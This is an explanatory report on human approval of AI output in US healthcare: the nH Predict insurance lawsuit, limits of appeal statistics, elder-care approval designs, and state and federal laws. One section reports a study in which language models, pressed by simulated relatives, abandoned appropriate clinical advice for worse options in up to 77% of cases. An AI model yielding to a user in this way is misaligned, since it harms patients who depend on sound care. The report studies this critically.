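The dispute over nH Predict concerns care that patients are still receiving. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare coverage. nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care she will need after leaving hospital.

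Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, recounts the lawsuit that his estate and another family began in November 2023. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The families allege that the company let an algorithm's prediction override what patients' own doctors thought they needed.

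UnitedHealth has publicly denied that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need and says physicians decide coverage under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a physician may sign every refusal after the prediction has already settled the outcome. According to the newsletter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average over many patients, some could stay much longer than predicted, but only if others left early.

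A target like this could make the approval gate ineffective even if the physician had plenty of time. Staff who must meet the predicted date have a reason to look for signs that the patient is ready to leave and to give less weight to signs that she isn't. The physician would then review a file that already supported ending coverage. Unlike in PxDx, where the alleged failure is that nobody opened the file, a physician here could read every page and still be steered towards the software's answer.

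In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed part of the families' case to proceed. He dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but kept those based on the wording of the plans (midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). As in the Cigna case, the wording matters because the insurer promised a human decision. The plan materials stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026).

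On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose much more about how it uses the tool, including records on whether UnitedHealth designed it to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. These records could settle that question, which can't be answered from the signatures on refusals.

The case was still at this preparatory stage in September. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. The company wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price. The families had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline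 for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. No court has found that nH Predict wrongly ended anyone's care. Humana, which also used the tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

The complaint in the UnitedHealth case alleges that about 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts often misreport the first figure as nH Predict's error rate. Out of 10,000 refusals, those rates would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate among the other 9,980 would be unknown because nobody appealed them.

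Let *a* be the share of refusals that patients appeal, *v* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. If every successful appeal means that the refusal was wrong, and every failed one that it was right, the error rate for all refusals is

*a*·*v* + (1 − *a*)·*u*

Appeals provide *a* and *v* but not *u*, and the table shows that they narrow the answer only a little. The second column uses the newsletter's figures for all of Medicare Advantage in 2023, when insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve care.

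| | Alleged in the UnitedHealth case | All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that patients appealed | 0.2% | 12% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 90% | 80% |
| Error rate if every unappealed refusal was right | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Error rate if every unappealed refusal was wrong | 99.98% | 97.6% |

The 0.2% appeal rate may be wrong for nursing care. Rogin, reporting for PBS, gave the same rate for 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021, but Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 60 times as often in 2023.

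Patients who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases or a doctor willing to write letters, which would make the error rate among other refusals lower than 90%. But the patients with the most to lose may also be too ill to appeal, and refusals of their claims could be wrong just as often. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the patient may have sent records that the insurer hadn't seen.

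High reversal rates are still a good reason to investigate. The newsletter reports that federal investigators examined refused nursing stays that patients had appealed and found that about 95% were eventually approved, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. It would be surprising if almost all the mistakes were among the patients who appealed.

An insurer or regulator could directly estimate the error rate among unappealed refusals by having independent physicians review a random sample of them without seeing the original decision. If the physicians found 40 wrong refusals in a sample of 200, the true rate would probably be between 15% and 26%, a far better estimate than another thousand appeals would provide.

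### Records that show whether anyone examined the case

The insurer's software usually records enough to show whether a doctor examined a case before signing the refusal, although each record has limits.

| Record | Sign that the review was a formality | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Doctor signs within seconds | Some refusals really are simple, and a long time may only mean an open screen |
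| Documents opened | Doctor signs without opening the patient's notes | An opened document may go unread |
| Refusal rate by reviewer | Doctor upholds nearly every refusal the software proposes | The software may be right, or colleagues may get different cases |
| Date coverage ends | Most stays end on the predicted day | The prediction may be accurate |
| Reversals on appeal | Many of one doctor's refusals fail on appeal | Few patients appeal, and some add new evidence |

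ProPublica found that one Cigna medical director had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had spent eight hours on these claims on each of the roughly 41 working days in that period, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Nobody can examine a patient's history in that time, so the count alone rules out individual review of most of the claims, provided that it is accurate and each entry was a separate decision.

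A doctor's denial rate can also show whether she ever disagrees with the algorithm. If PxDx wrongly flagged only 1% of 121,000 claims, and the doctor reviewing them noticed a third of those mistakes, she should have approved about 400. The published figures include her denials but not how many flagged claims she approved. Cigna could answer much of the criticism by publishing that number. To compare doctors fairly, the insurer would also need to assign cases at random, because otherwise a high denial rate could just reflect weaker claims.

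A log of which documents the reviewer opened is harder to explain away. If the reason for a test appears only in the doctor's notes, a reviewer who didn't open them can't have considered that reason. For nursing stays, the log should show whether the reviewer opened the latest therapy notes, because a patient who was improving last week may have fallen since.

Insurers already track how fast their reviewers work, often to speed them up. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. A later ProPublica report, reposted by PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorization request and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do the work well in that time. A regulator could use the same data to find reviews that were too fast, but reviewers could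 easily meet a fixed minimum time by leaving a case open on the screen.

Even good records wouldn't show that a denial was right, because reviewers looking for errors can miss most of them, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment did.

### What the rules now require

Medicare Advantage plans must have a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise review any denial on medical grounds before issuing it. Since 2024, federal rules have also stated explicitly that plans must consider the individual patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, after Lokken had lost his coverage, CMS issued guidance that addressed almost exactly what the families allege about nH Predict. Under the guidance, a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone.

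California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. The software must use the patient's own circumstances, not only group data, and the state can inspect it. The plaintiffs in the PxDx case cite an older California law that already required a qualified human to decide, so the state's power to inspect the software may prove more useful than the repeated requirement for a human decision.

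Arizona's HB 2175 addresses batch signing more directly. Since July 2026, it has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on medical grounds, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Denying 50 unopened claims with one click would be very hard to reconcile with these requirements. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't list the documents a doctor must open, so a regulator would still need the insurer's logs to prove a violation.

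State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely overrides them for Medicare Advantage, which is why the UnitedHealth families lost several of their state claims. It also shields many large employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. The wording of the plan may protect these patients more than a state AI law would, which helps explain why both lawsuits depend so heavily on it.

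The federal government has brought algorithmic review into traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for few services. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help check requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it.

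The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. A clinician who approves more requests therefore tends to reduce the income of the company she reviews for. CMS could limit this pressure to deny requests by paying for independent review of a random sample of denials and recovering the company's share of the savings from any that were wrong.

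## Approving AI output in elder care

An approval gate needs a clinician, and in elder care there may not be one in the building. Care aides, who help people wash, dress, eat and walk, give most of the hands-on care in nursing homes, and relatives give most of it at home. *CAREMIRROR* (Shi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 11.5 million people in the United States gave 18.4 billion hours of unpaid dementia care in 2023, or almost 31 hours a week each. A nurse may visit once a week, and the physician may know the patient mainly from phone calls and test results.

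Dementia also makes patients less able to catch errors, a safety check that is assumed in other settings. A person with dementia may not notice that a tablet is the wrong colour or that a message describes somebody else's illness, which is a reason to have someone else approve AI output. But many people with dementia can still make many of their own decisions, and requiring a nurse or a daughter to approve everything can take those decisions away.

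### A suggested change to a fall-prevention plan

Suppose the 74-year-old woman who broke her hip stays on in the nursing home and now has mild dementia. At 11 p.m. an aide records that she has got up alone three times to look for the toilet. Software reads the note and suggests three changes to her fall-prevention plan: aides should offer to take her to the toilet every two hours, a sensor should sound an alarm when she leaves her bed, and she should not walk without someone beside her.

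With an approval gate, the suggestions wait in a registered nurse's queue. If the next one starts work at 7 a.m., the old plan stays in effect for eight hours. An on-call nurse could approve the change by phone, but she would be assessing a woman she can't see, based on a note that an aide wrote in a hurry.

An advisory-only design depends on a clinician reading the advice. At night the only reader may be an aide, who can help straight away but has no authority to change the care plan and may not realise that the problem began with a new sleeping pill. If she treats the advice as an instruction, the software is in effect operating autonomously.

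| | Approval gate | Advice shown only to the nurse | Advice shown to the aide |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the night | Old plan stands | Old plan stands | Aide can act at once |
| If the suggestion is wrong | It does harm only if the nurse signs it | It does harm only if the nurse adopts it | It does harm as soon as the aide follows it |
| If the real cause is a new medicine | Nurse may notice before signing | Nurse may notice if she reads the advice | Probably nobody notices before morning |

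The harm from waiting builds up slowly. If the woman has a 1% chance of falling on any night, and regular offers of help would halve it, one night's delay adds half a percentage point to her risk. Two weeks' delay adds about six points. An overnight wait is therefore tolerable, but unanswered requests need a backup reviewer, just as urgent hospital alerts do, because leaving them in the queue indefinitely is not acceptable.

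The three changes also need different levels of approval. Offering to take her to the toilet uses staff time, but she can say no, so a standing order could let aides start it without waiting for the nurse. The alarm may frighten her, and a ban on walking alone would restrict her freedom and could weaken her legs, making a later fall more likely. Those two changes should wait for the nurse's approval, and someone should ask the woman what she thinks of them.

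The nurse has the training and the authority to approve the change, but the aide may know why the woman gets up. Perhaps she can't find the toilet because someone turns off the corridor light at ten. Neither the nurse nor the software will get this from a note that records only how often she got up. A good draft would therefore include a question for the aide to answer before the nurse reviews it.

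### What nurses sign in US nursing homes

Federal law already requires a mixture of this kind in the main assessment of each nursing home resident. Under eCFR's *§ 483.20 Resident assessment*, staff must observe and talk to the resident, and must also talk to licensed and unlicensed direct care staff on all shifts. The home must complete the assessment within 14 days of admission and repeat it within 14 days of a significant change in the resident's condition and at least once a year, with shorter reviews every three months. It must then use the results to write and revise the care plan.

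The standard form for this is the Minimum Data Set (MDS), which includes memory, mood, continence, diagnoses and the ability to walk. It also determines much of the home's income. The North Carolina health department's slides, *MDS Training Session 6 Sections X Z Transmission*, describe how a fixed formula turns the answers into payment groups for therapy, nursing and other services.

The form has two kinds of signature. A registered nurse certifies that the assessment is complete, and each person who filled in a part certifies that the part is accurate. The registered nurse's signature therefore does not approve every answer. NCDHHS places the main responsibility for an answer on the person who selected it. CMS's guidance for inspectors, *Appendix PP State Operations Manual* (2025), applies the duty to certify accuracy to computer-generated forms too. If software selects "pneumonia" and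 a nurse signs that part of the form, she is as responsible for the diagnosis as if she had selected it herself.

These signatures work as an approval gate for the form but only partly for care. The home must have physician's orders for a resident's immediate care from the day she arrives, and staff can start helping her to the toilet long before anyone completes an assessment. A resident who got up three times last night needs that help well before the 14-day deadline.

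### How suggested codes get into the assessment

Software can enter an answer on the form, suggest one for a nurse to accept, or raise an alert elsewhere. Two products require approval of the AI's answers. DolphinCare's *AI-POWERED TOOL FOR MDS TEAMS* advertises suggested answers inside the electronic record, with sources shown so they can be checked. The help page for another product, *MDS 3.0*, tells staff to approve a suggested change with a thumbs up or reject it with a thumbs down. After a rejection, the software doesn't repeat the suggestion for that patient unless it finds new evidence.

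Filling in answers automatically is riskier, because an answer stays in the form unless someone removes it. In *Prevent Technology-Related Minimum Data Set Coding Errors* (McGill, 2022), a nurse who trains assessment staff describes how a signer who appears careful can miss wrong answers filled in this way. Her cases are invented, so they illustrate how mistakes happen but don't measure how often.

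In one case, the software fills in a resident's walking ability from the aides' daily records, which list no walking that week. But she walked 25 feet along the corridor on six days, using a frame and helped by an aide from a separate exercise programme. The nurse enters that programme elsewhere on the same form without noticing the contradiction. A fall-prevention plan drawn from this assessment would be based on the false premise that she doesn't walk.

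In another, the software marks pneumonia as a current diagnosis for a woman who had it on admission nearly three months earlier. The nurse confirms that a physician signed the diagnosis list within the last 60 days and accepts the software's answer. But the form's instructions also require the illness to have affected the woman's condition or care during the past seven days, which the nurse doesn't check. A log would record that she opened the right document and spent time on it.

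Zimmet, in *RAI for the RAI*, argues that homes should avoid suggested answers. His consultancy developed a tool that overlaid them on the form, but dropped it after a court convicted a hospital nurse in a case involving automated record software. The firm now sells an advisory-only tool whose alerts appear outside the form, so the nurse has to enter any change herself. Zimmet expects nurses to gradually stop checking once a system supplies answers they only have to confirm. Connole quotes a colleague of his who says this takes "a matter of weeks".

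Both men have an interest in the alert design, and neither offers measurements. Their prediction fits the experiments on automation bias, in which physicians missed most of the errors in AI drafts. But alerts alone don't solve the problem. In McGill's third case, checking software raises 12 alerts about a completed form. The nurse reads several that need no change, dismisses the rest unread, and misses the one about wound care that she had forgotten to record.

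### Higher payments as a reason to approve

Nursing homes may gain financially when their staff approve the AI's suggestions, whereas insurers can save money when their physicians sign refusals. DolphinCare advertises $15 to $75 more in payments per patient per day, which would be roughly $110,000 to $550,000 a year for a home with 20 such patients. According to the *MDS 3.0* help page, the estimated change in the payment rate adjusts when a nurse rejects a suggestion, so she can see how much money the home would lose.

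Higher payments don't prove that the codes are false, because busy nurses overlook real conditions and the home then gets too little for the care it gives. But software built to find missing income may catch only the errors that leave a home underpaid. A home could test this by counting how many suggestions would lower its payment. If almost none do, either its nurses rarely claim too much or the software doesn't check for it.

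Federal law penalises false certification, but probably not careless approval. A person who "willfully and knowingly" certifies a materially false statement faces a fine of up to $1,000 per assessment, before inflation adjustments, and one who causes someone else to do so faces up to $5,000. A nurse who accepts a suggestion without reading it may not know that it is false. But Zimmet warns that a provider without working checks is exposed to claims that it knowingly billed for care it may not have delivered.

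DolphinCare also advertises 96% accuracy for its models. If that figure applied to every suggested answer, a form with 50 suggestions would contain two wrong ones on average, and a nurse would have to find them. Hiding the payment effect until she has decided would remove one reason to stop looking. Neither vendor page reports what share of wrong suggestions nurses catch. The home could measure this by having a second nurse complete a random sample of forms without seeing the suggestions.

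### When a relative steers the advice

At home, the person who talks to the AI is often the patient's son or daughter. The patient then depends on how well the AI separates what the relative wants from what the patient needs. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* with 450 simulated cases, 150 about older adults and the rest about children and animals.

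Each case came from clinical guidelines or reference works and paired a recommended course with a clinically worse one. A language model played the relative, and the model under test played the physician. In one version, the relative asked a neutral question and followed up on the answer. In another, the relative wanted the worse option and kept asking for it. The facts about the patient stayed the same. Another language model then judged whether the advice was still appropriate after up to five exchanges.

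The table shows how many cases involving older adults later received inappropriate advice, counting only those in which the model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate.

| Model | Neutral follow-up | Relative wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 5% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 47% |
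| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16% | 68% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49% | 77% |

The increase was larger than chance would easily explain for every model except Kimi K2.5, and most of it came after the first reply. Across all three kinds of patient, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of cases in its first reply to a relative who wanted the worse option, and in 42% after one more exchange. Several models were weak on decisions about support, rehabilitation and safety, which include fall prevention.

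The true effect may be smaller. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations, including 30 matched pairs. In those pairs, pressure raised the failure rate by 47 percentage points according to the automatic judge, but by 20 and 17 points according to the trainees, partly because they saw failures in neutral conversations that the judge had passed. With so few pairs, the trainees' results could just about be due to chance. Real relatives may also give way sooner than the simulated ones, which were instructed to persist.

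Mishra and colleagues then took 112 of the cases in which the older person could plausibly have asked for advice herself, and compared the same request from the patient and from her adult child. Pressure from the patient raised the failure rate by 35 points, and pressure from the child raised it by 33. The similarity is troubling because an adult child can't accept a worse treatment for the patient the way she can accept it for herself. Under American Medical Association guidance, which Mishra and colleagues cite, people who decide for a patient should follow her known wishes or her best interests.

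Few of the models' replies included a question about the patient's own preferences or a recommendation to check them. When the relative wanted the worse option, about 13% of the replies where a conversation first went wrong included either one. Among conversations that stayed appropriate to the end, 18% of final replies did.

These results matter for deciding who should approve AI output. Suppose the woman in the fall example goes home, and her daughter, terrified of another broken hip, asks an AI for a plan that keeps her mother in a chair. The AI first recommends supervised walking practice, but after three more messages it drafts the plan the daughter asked for. If the daughter also approves the plan, her approval adds nothing, because the draft already reflects her wishes.

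A nurse would be a better check, but only if she can see how the draft came about, because the final plan may look reasonable by itself. Along with the plan, she should see the AI's first recommendation, the daughter's messages, and a field for what the mother wants. If that field is empty, the software shouldn't let anyone sign until someone has asked the mother or recorded why asking was impossible.

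Relatives often have good reasons for what they ask. Mishra and colleagues tested different styles of communication and found the highest failure rates when worries about whether care was manageable were combined with a wish for the worse option. A daughter who can't lift her mother needs a plan she can carry out, and an AI that only repeats the guideline doesn't help her. The nurse may be able to arrange a walking frame or a visiting therapist, which the AI can't do.

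Instructions to the model reduce failures somewhat. In the cases about children, Mishra and colleagues told the models to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the parent's preferences. Failures under pressure fell from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5, so reviewers would still have many to catch.

### What dementia caregivers want to approve themselves

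The record also covers relatives, because their exhaustion or depression affects how long they can keep giving care. Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people who care for someone with dementia and showed them a prototype called CareMirror. It has a questionnaire, mood check-ins and a chatbot for caregivers, and a separate screen where clinicians could see how the caregiver is coping.

The caregivers generally liked the idea that a clinician might notice they were struggling, but several wanted to give permission before the app sent anything to the clinic. One caregiver said they would be "less willing to have an honest conversation" with the chatbot if reporting were automatic. Another suggested listing at the start what the app may and may not pass on.

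The caregiver first decides whether to disclose something, and the clinician then decides whether it is accurate and relevant enough for the record. Neither can make the other's decision, because each may lack information the other has. A nurse can't tell from a summary that a daughter typed "I can't do this any more" at 3 a.m. and felt better by breakfast, and the daughter may not know that her sleeplessness matters to her mother's nighttime care plan.

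One participant worried that an invented detail in an AI summary could end up in medical records, and trusted a system more if a professional was involved. Shi and colleagues recommend that caregivers be able to read and correct a summary before sharing it, and that clinicians be able to distinguish a caregiver's own words from the AI's. The sample was small and came from online communities. Participants were reacting to a prototype, and no clinicians took part, so the study can't show whether a clinic would have time to respond to signs of distress, and receiving them without responding may be worse than never asking.

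The study didn't interview people with dementia either. If a daughter may decide what an app shares about her, her mother has at least as strong a claim to be asked before an app summarises her confusion or incontinence for the clinic, and in the early stages of dementia she can often answer.

### Protection and the older person's own say

In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how people with cognitive impairment experience such checks. The 45 participants, all aged 60 or over, used apps for health questions, memory training, health management or companionship. Their impairment was mild in 22 cases, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 participants directly and learned about the other 14 from seven doctors and seven relatives.

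Several of the apps required another person's involvement. One gave a 70-year-old man advice with an instruction not to decide by himself and to show it to his daughter, who read it and told him what to do. Another man, aged 60 and with mild impairment, couldn't change the time of a reminder because the app required a second person's face scan. This requirement is a hard stop that works like an approval gate, except that the approver needn't be a clinician.

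Doctors in the study liked these arrangements because they made someone accountable. For almost all participants with mild impairment, the apps' safeguards conflicted with their independence or convenience. A 67-year-old man whose app kept referring him to his family about decisions he felt able to make said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman with mild impairment complained that the safeguards had turned tasks she could do alone into long procedures involving other people.

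People with severe impairment seemed to have far fewer complaints, but this is weak evidence that the checks suited them. All 31 people the researchers interviewed directly had mild or moderate impairment, so every account of severe impairment came from a doctor or a relative. One of them said a woman "just does whatever she's told". She may have been content, or no longer able to object. Meng and colleagues warn against reading silence as satisfaction. One man with moderate impairment did say he would once have been angry about the limited information but now found it "just right".

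The interviews can't show how much harm the checks prevented, because nobody counted wrong outputs or measured how often a daughter caught one. There is no reason to assume that a relative with no medical training would do better than the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages. To measure the checks' effect, researchers could randomly assign people with mild impairment to an app that requires confirmation either for every change or only for medicines, then compare the harmful mistakes and the tasks people gave up on.

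A check can also keep information from the person it is about. Some health apps in the study could send abnormal readings straight to a caregiver instead of showing them only to the user. With more severe impairment, doctors and relatives often filtered the AI's suggestions, so the person heard only their version. If the woman in the nursing home asks an AI why she feels dizzy, and the answer goes to her daughter for approval, the daughter may hold it back to spare her worry. The woman then doesn't know that her new sleeping pill might be the cause, so she can't mention it to the nurse.

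It would be better to treat information and action separately. Changing a dose or switching off an alarm can injure someone within hours, so a clinician should approve it. A wrong explanation of dizziness does less harm, and withholding an explanation also has drawbacks. The software could give a patient who asks about dizziness a cautious answer at once and tell the nurse about the question. A wrong explanation may still lead the patient to stop a medicine, but that risk justifies blocking only instructions about medicines, rather than every answer.

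People in the early stages of dementia could also choose their own safeguards. The woman could decide now who may see her readings, who may approve changes, and which decisions she wants to keep making for as long as she can. A nurse would review the choices with her every few months and whenever her condition changed. One of the caregivers wanted a similar list of permissions for her own data.

For small decisions, retrospective review protects people while restricting their independence less than prior approval does. Meng and colleagues cite the principle of "dignity of risk", which holds that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks. Under that principle, the man with the reminder could have changed the time himself. His family would have seen the change afterwards and could have asked him about it if the new time clashed with his medicines.

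## Laws that require approval and laws that exempt advice

Some laws set how much approval AI output needs, so hospitals, care homes and families can't always choose for themselves. These laws differ mainly in what they require of clinicians. Illinois requires therapists to review and approve AI treatment plans. California requires hospitals to preserve clinicians' ability to use their own judgment. US federal law exempts some software from regulation if a clinician could check its advice, even if the clinician never does. Utah has waived its own rules for some AI prescriptions. Laws on insurance denials usually require a physician's decision only when the insurer refuses to pay.

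### Approval of AI therapy plans in Illinois

Illinois comes closest to writing an approval gate into law. The General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, a 2025 law on therapy, forbids licensed professionals to let AI "generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without review and approval by the licensed professional". Even with their approval, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm.

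Suppose a counsellor uses software to draft a plan of 12 weekly sessions for a man with panic attacks. She must review and approve the plan before she uses it. She can't let a chatbot run the sessions, even if she reads every transcript afterwards.

The law requires both review and approval but defines neither. It sets no minimum review time, doesn't list the notes a clinician must open, and doesn't require a log. A clinician who clicks "approve" without reading the plan breaks the law because she hasn't reviewed it. The state would need the software's records to prove she hadn't read it, as regulators do with insurance denials.

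The rule also seems to leave out psychiatrists. Its list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses, and ends with anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy "except for a physician".

According to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026), Colorado and Maine also allow AI treatment plans that a clinician reviews and approves. Nevada generally bars therapists from using AI for anything beyond administrative tasks. Rhode Island, with limited exceptions, bars them from using it to determine treatment plans.

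### A disclaimer that review removes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025, gives clinics a reason to review AI messages but doesn't require them to. A clinic that uses generative AI to communicate with a patient about her health must tell her so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout a chat, and at the start and end of an audio message.

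The exemption lets clinics substitute review for the warning, which would make more sense if reviewers caught more errors than the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment did. Suppose a clinic drafts 1,000 messages with AI, 50 of them are wrong, and staff catch and correct a third of those. About 33 patients then get a wrong message with no sign that software wrote it. Without review, 50 patients would get a wrong message with a disclaimer. Review protects more patients unless the disclaimer leads more than a third of those 50 to question the message. A clinic can also do both, as the University of California San Diego does.

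The law also allows review by anyone licensed under the part of the state code that covers the health professions. On that wording alone, an optometrist could review a message about chemotherapy.

### How "reviewing and approving" left California's AB 1979

California later considered a much broader rule. Assembly Member Mia Bonta introduced AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, in February 2026. Its main clause changed a great deal before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

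| Version | Main rule on AI and professional judgement |
|---|---|
| 19 March | No AI for any activity that requires professional judgement |
| 9 April | No AI for tasks that replace professional judgement |
| 23 April | No clinical decision based solely on AI output, and a professional must exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on it |
| 2 July | Reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement when AI output informs care |
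| 30 September, as enacted | Same as 2 July |

The bill's March text, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026), would apparently have banned even a diagnostic aid that physicians were free to ignore. The next version, described in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' April *Bill Analysis* (2026), would have banned only AI that replaced a professional's judgement. It didn't define professional judgement, so a hospital would have had to guess which tools replaced it.

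The 23 April text came closest to an approval gate, because it assumed that a professional would review and approve decisions based on AI output. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that the change was a response to opposition from hospitals, technology companies and others. Under the new text, a "clinical decision" still included a lot of ordinary work, such as teaching patients about their health problems and passing information to the next shift, so a nurse might have had to approve every AI-drafted leaflet on wound care.

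By July the duty had become much weaker. According to a later *Bill Analysis* (2026) by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses the state's therapists and social workers, the legislature deleted the ban on decisions based solely on AI output. It also stopped requiring professionals to exercise judgement when approving a decision, and instead required employers to take reasonable steps so that professionals retain the ability to exercise it. Opponents had argued that the bill was too rigid and didn't distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them. The California Hospital Association ended up neutral, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

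The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), keeps the July wording. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the law as requiring steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgement, under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call". The statute requires less than that. If a hospital's software advises halving a metformin dose and a physician follows the advice without thinking, the hospital has probably complied, because she could have refused. It might not have complied if it disciplined physicians for rejecting the software's advice, or gave them so many cases that they had no time to consider any. The law doesn't define reasonable steps, so licensing boards and courts will have to decide what counts.

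Bonta's own argument for the bill shows the weakness of relying solely on clinicians' ability to judge for themselves. She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased model, even though they presumably had that ability.

AB 1979 is stricter about AI that acts without a clinician. A hospital or clinic may not use AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. AB 1979 doesn't define "independently", but a system that changes a dose four days before a pharmacist reviews it would be hard to defend. The law still allows both approval gates and advisory-only designs.

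A second ban, which matters particularly in nursing homes, prevents AI from directing or guiding unlicensed staff, such as care aides, in work that requires a licence. In the earlier example of the woman who gets up at night, software could probably suggest that the aide offer to take her to the toilet, but it couldn't instruct the aide to assess whether a new sleeping pill was causing her to get up if state law reserves that assessment for a nurse.

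On the day he signed AB 1979, Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage decisions in psychotherapy. The National Law Review reports that he objected, among other things, to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". That objection is reasonable if a clinic screens hundreds of people with a short questionnaire and a wrong result only means an unnecessary phone call, but weaker if the screening decides who doesn't get help. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, has said he will reintroduce it next session.

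### The federal exemption for advice

US federal law regulates the software rather than the clinician. The FDA can require a developer to show that a medical device is safe and effective before selling it, and software can count as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exclusion. To qualify, a software function must meet all four criteria in the statute:

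1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from another system that acquires such data.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
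4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Viz.ai's stroke software fails the first criterion because it analyses scans, so it is a device even though it only alerts a specialist. An app that advises a patient's daughter fails the third criterion because she isn't a health professional. Software that recommends a lower metformin dose to a physician could meet all four criteria if it displays the kidney result and the guideline behind the recommendation.

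The FDA revised its reading of these criteria on 6 January 2026. The criteria did not change, since only Congress can change them. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency reissued the document that sets out its reading on 29 January and now treats that version as current.

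Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, developers who wanted the exemption were safer offering a list of options than a single recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says the 2026 version more explicitly permits a single recommendation. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* adds that such software still technically fails to qualify for the exemption. However, the FDA has said it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

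A recommendation such as "halve the dose" gives the physician a single answer, which saves time when only one choice is sensible. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether only one is sensible, and a physician who sees one answer has less reason to consider alternatives than one who has to choose from three.

The other main revision concerns urgent decisions. Another article in the National Law Review explains that software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion under the 2022 guidance. The FDA has removed most of that language, though one passage still seems to apply the old rule. The FDA now also considers urgency under the fourth criterion, along with how much the software automates. A physician with two minutes to decide on a clot-dissolving drug may not be able to check the reasons for a recommendation, however clearly the software displays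 them. A sepsis tool is therefore more likely to be exempt than before, but exemption is not guaranteed.

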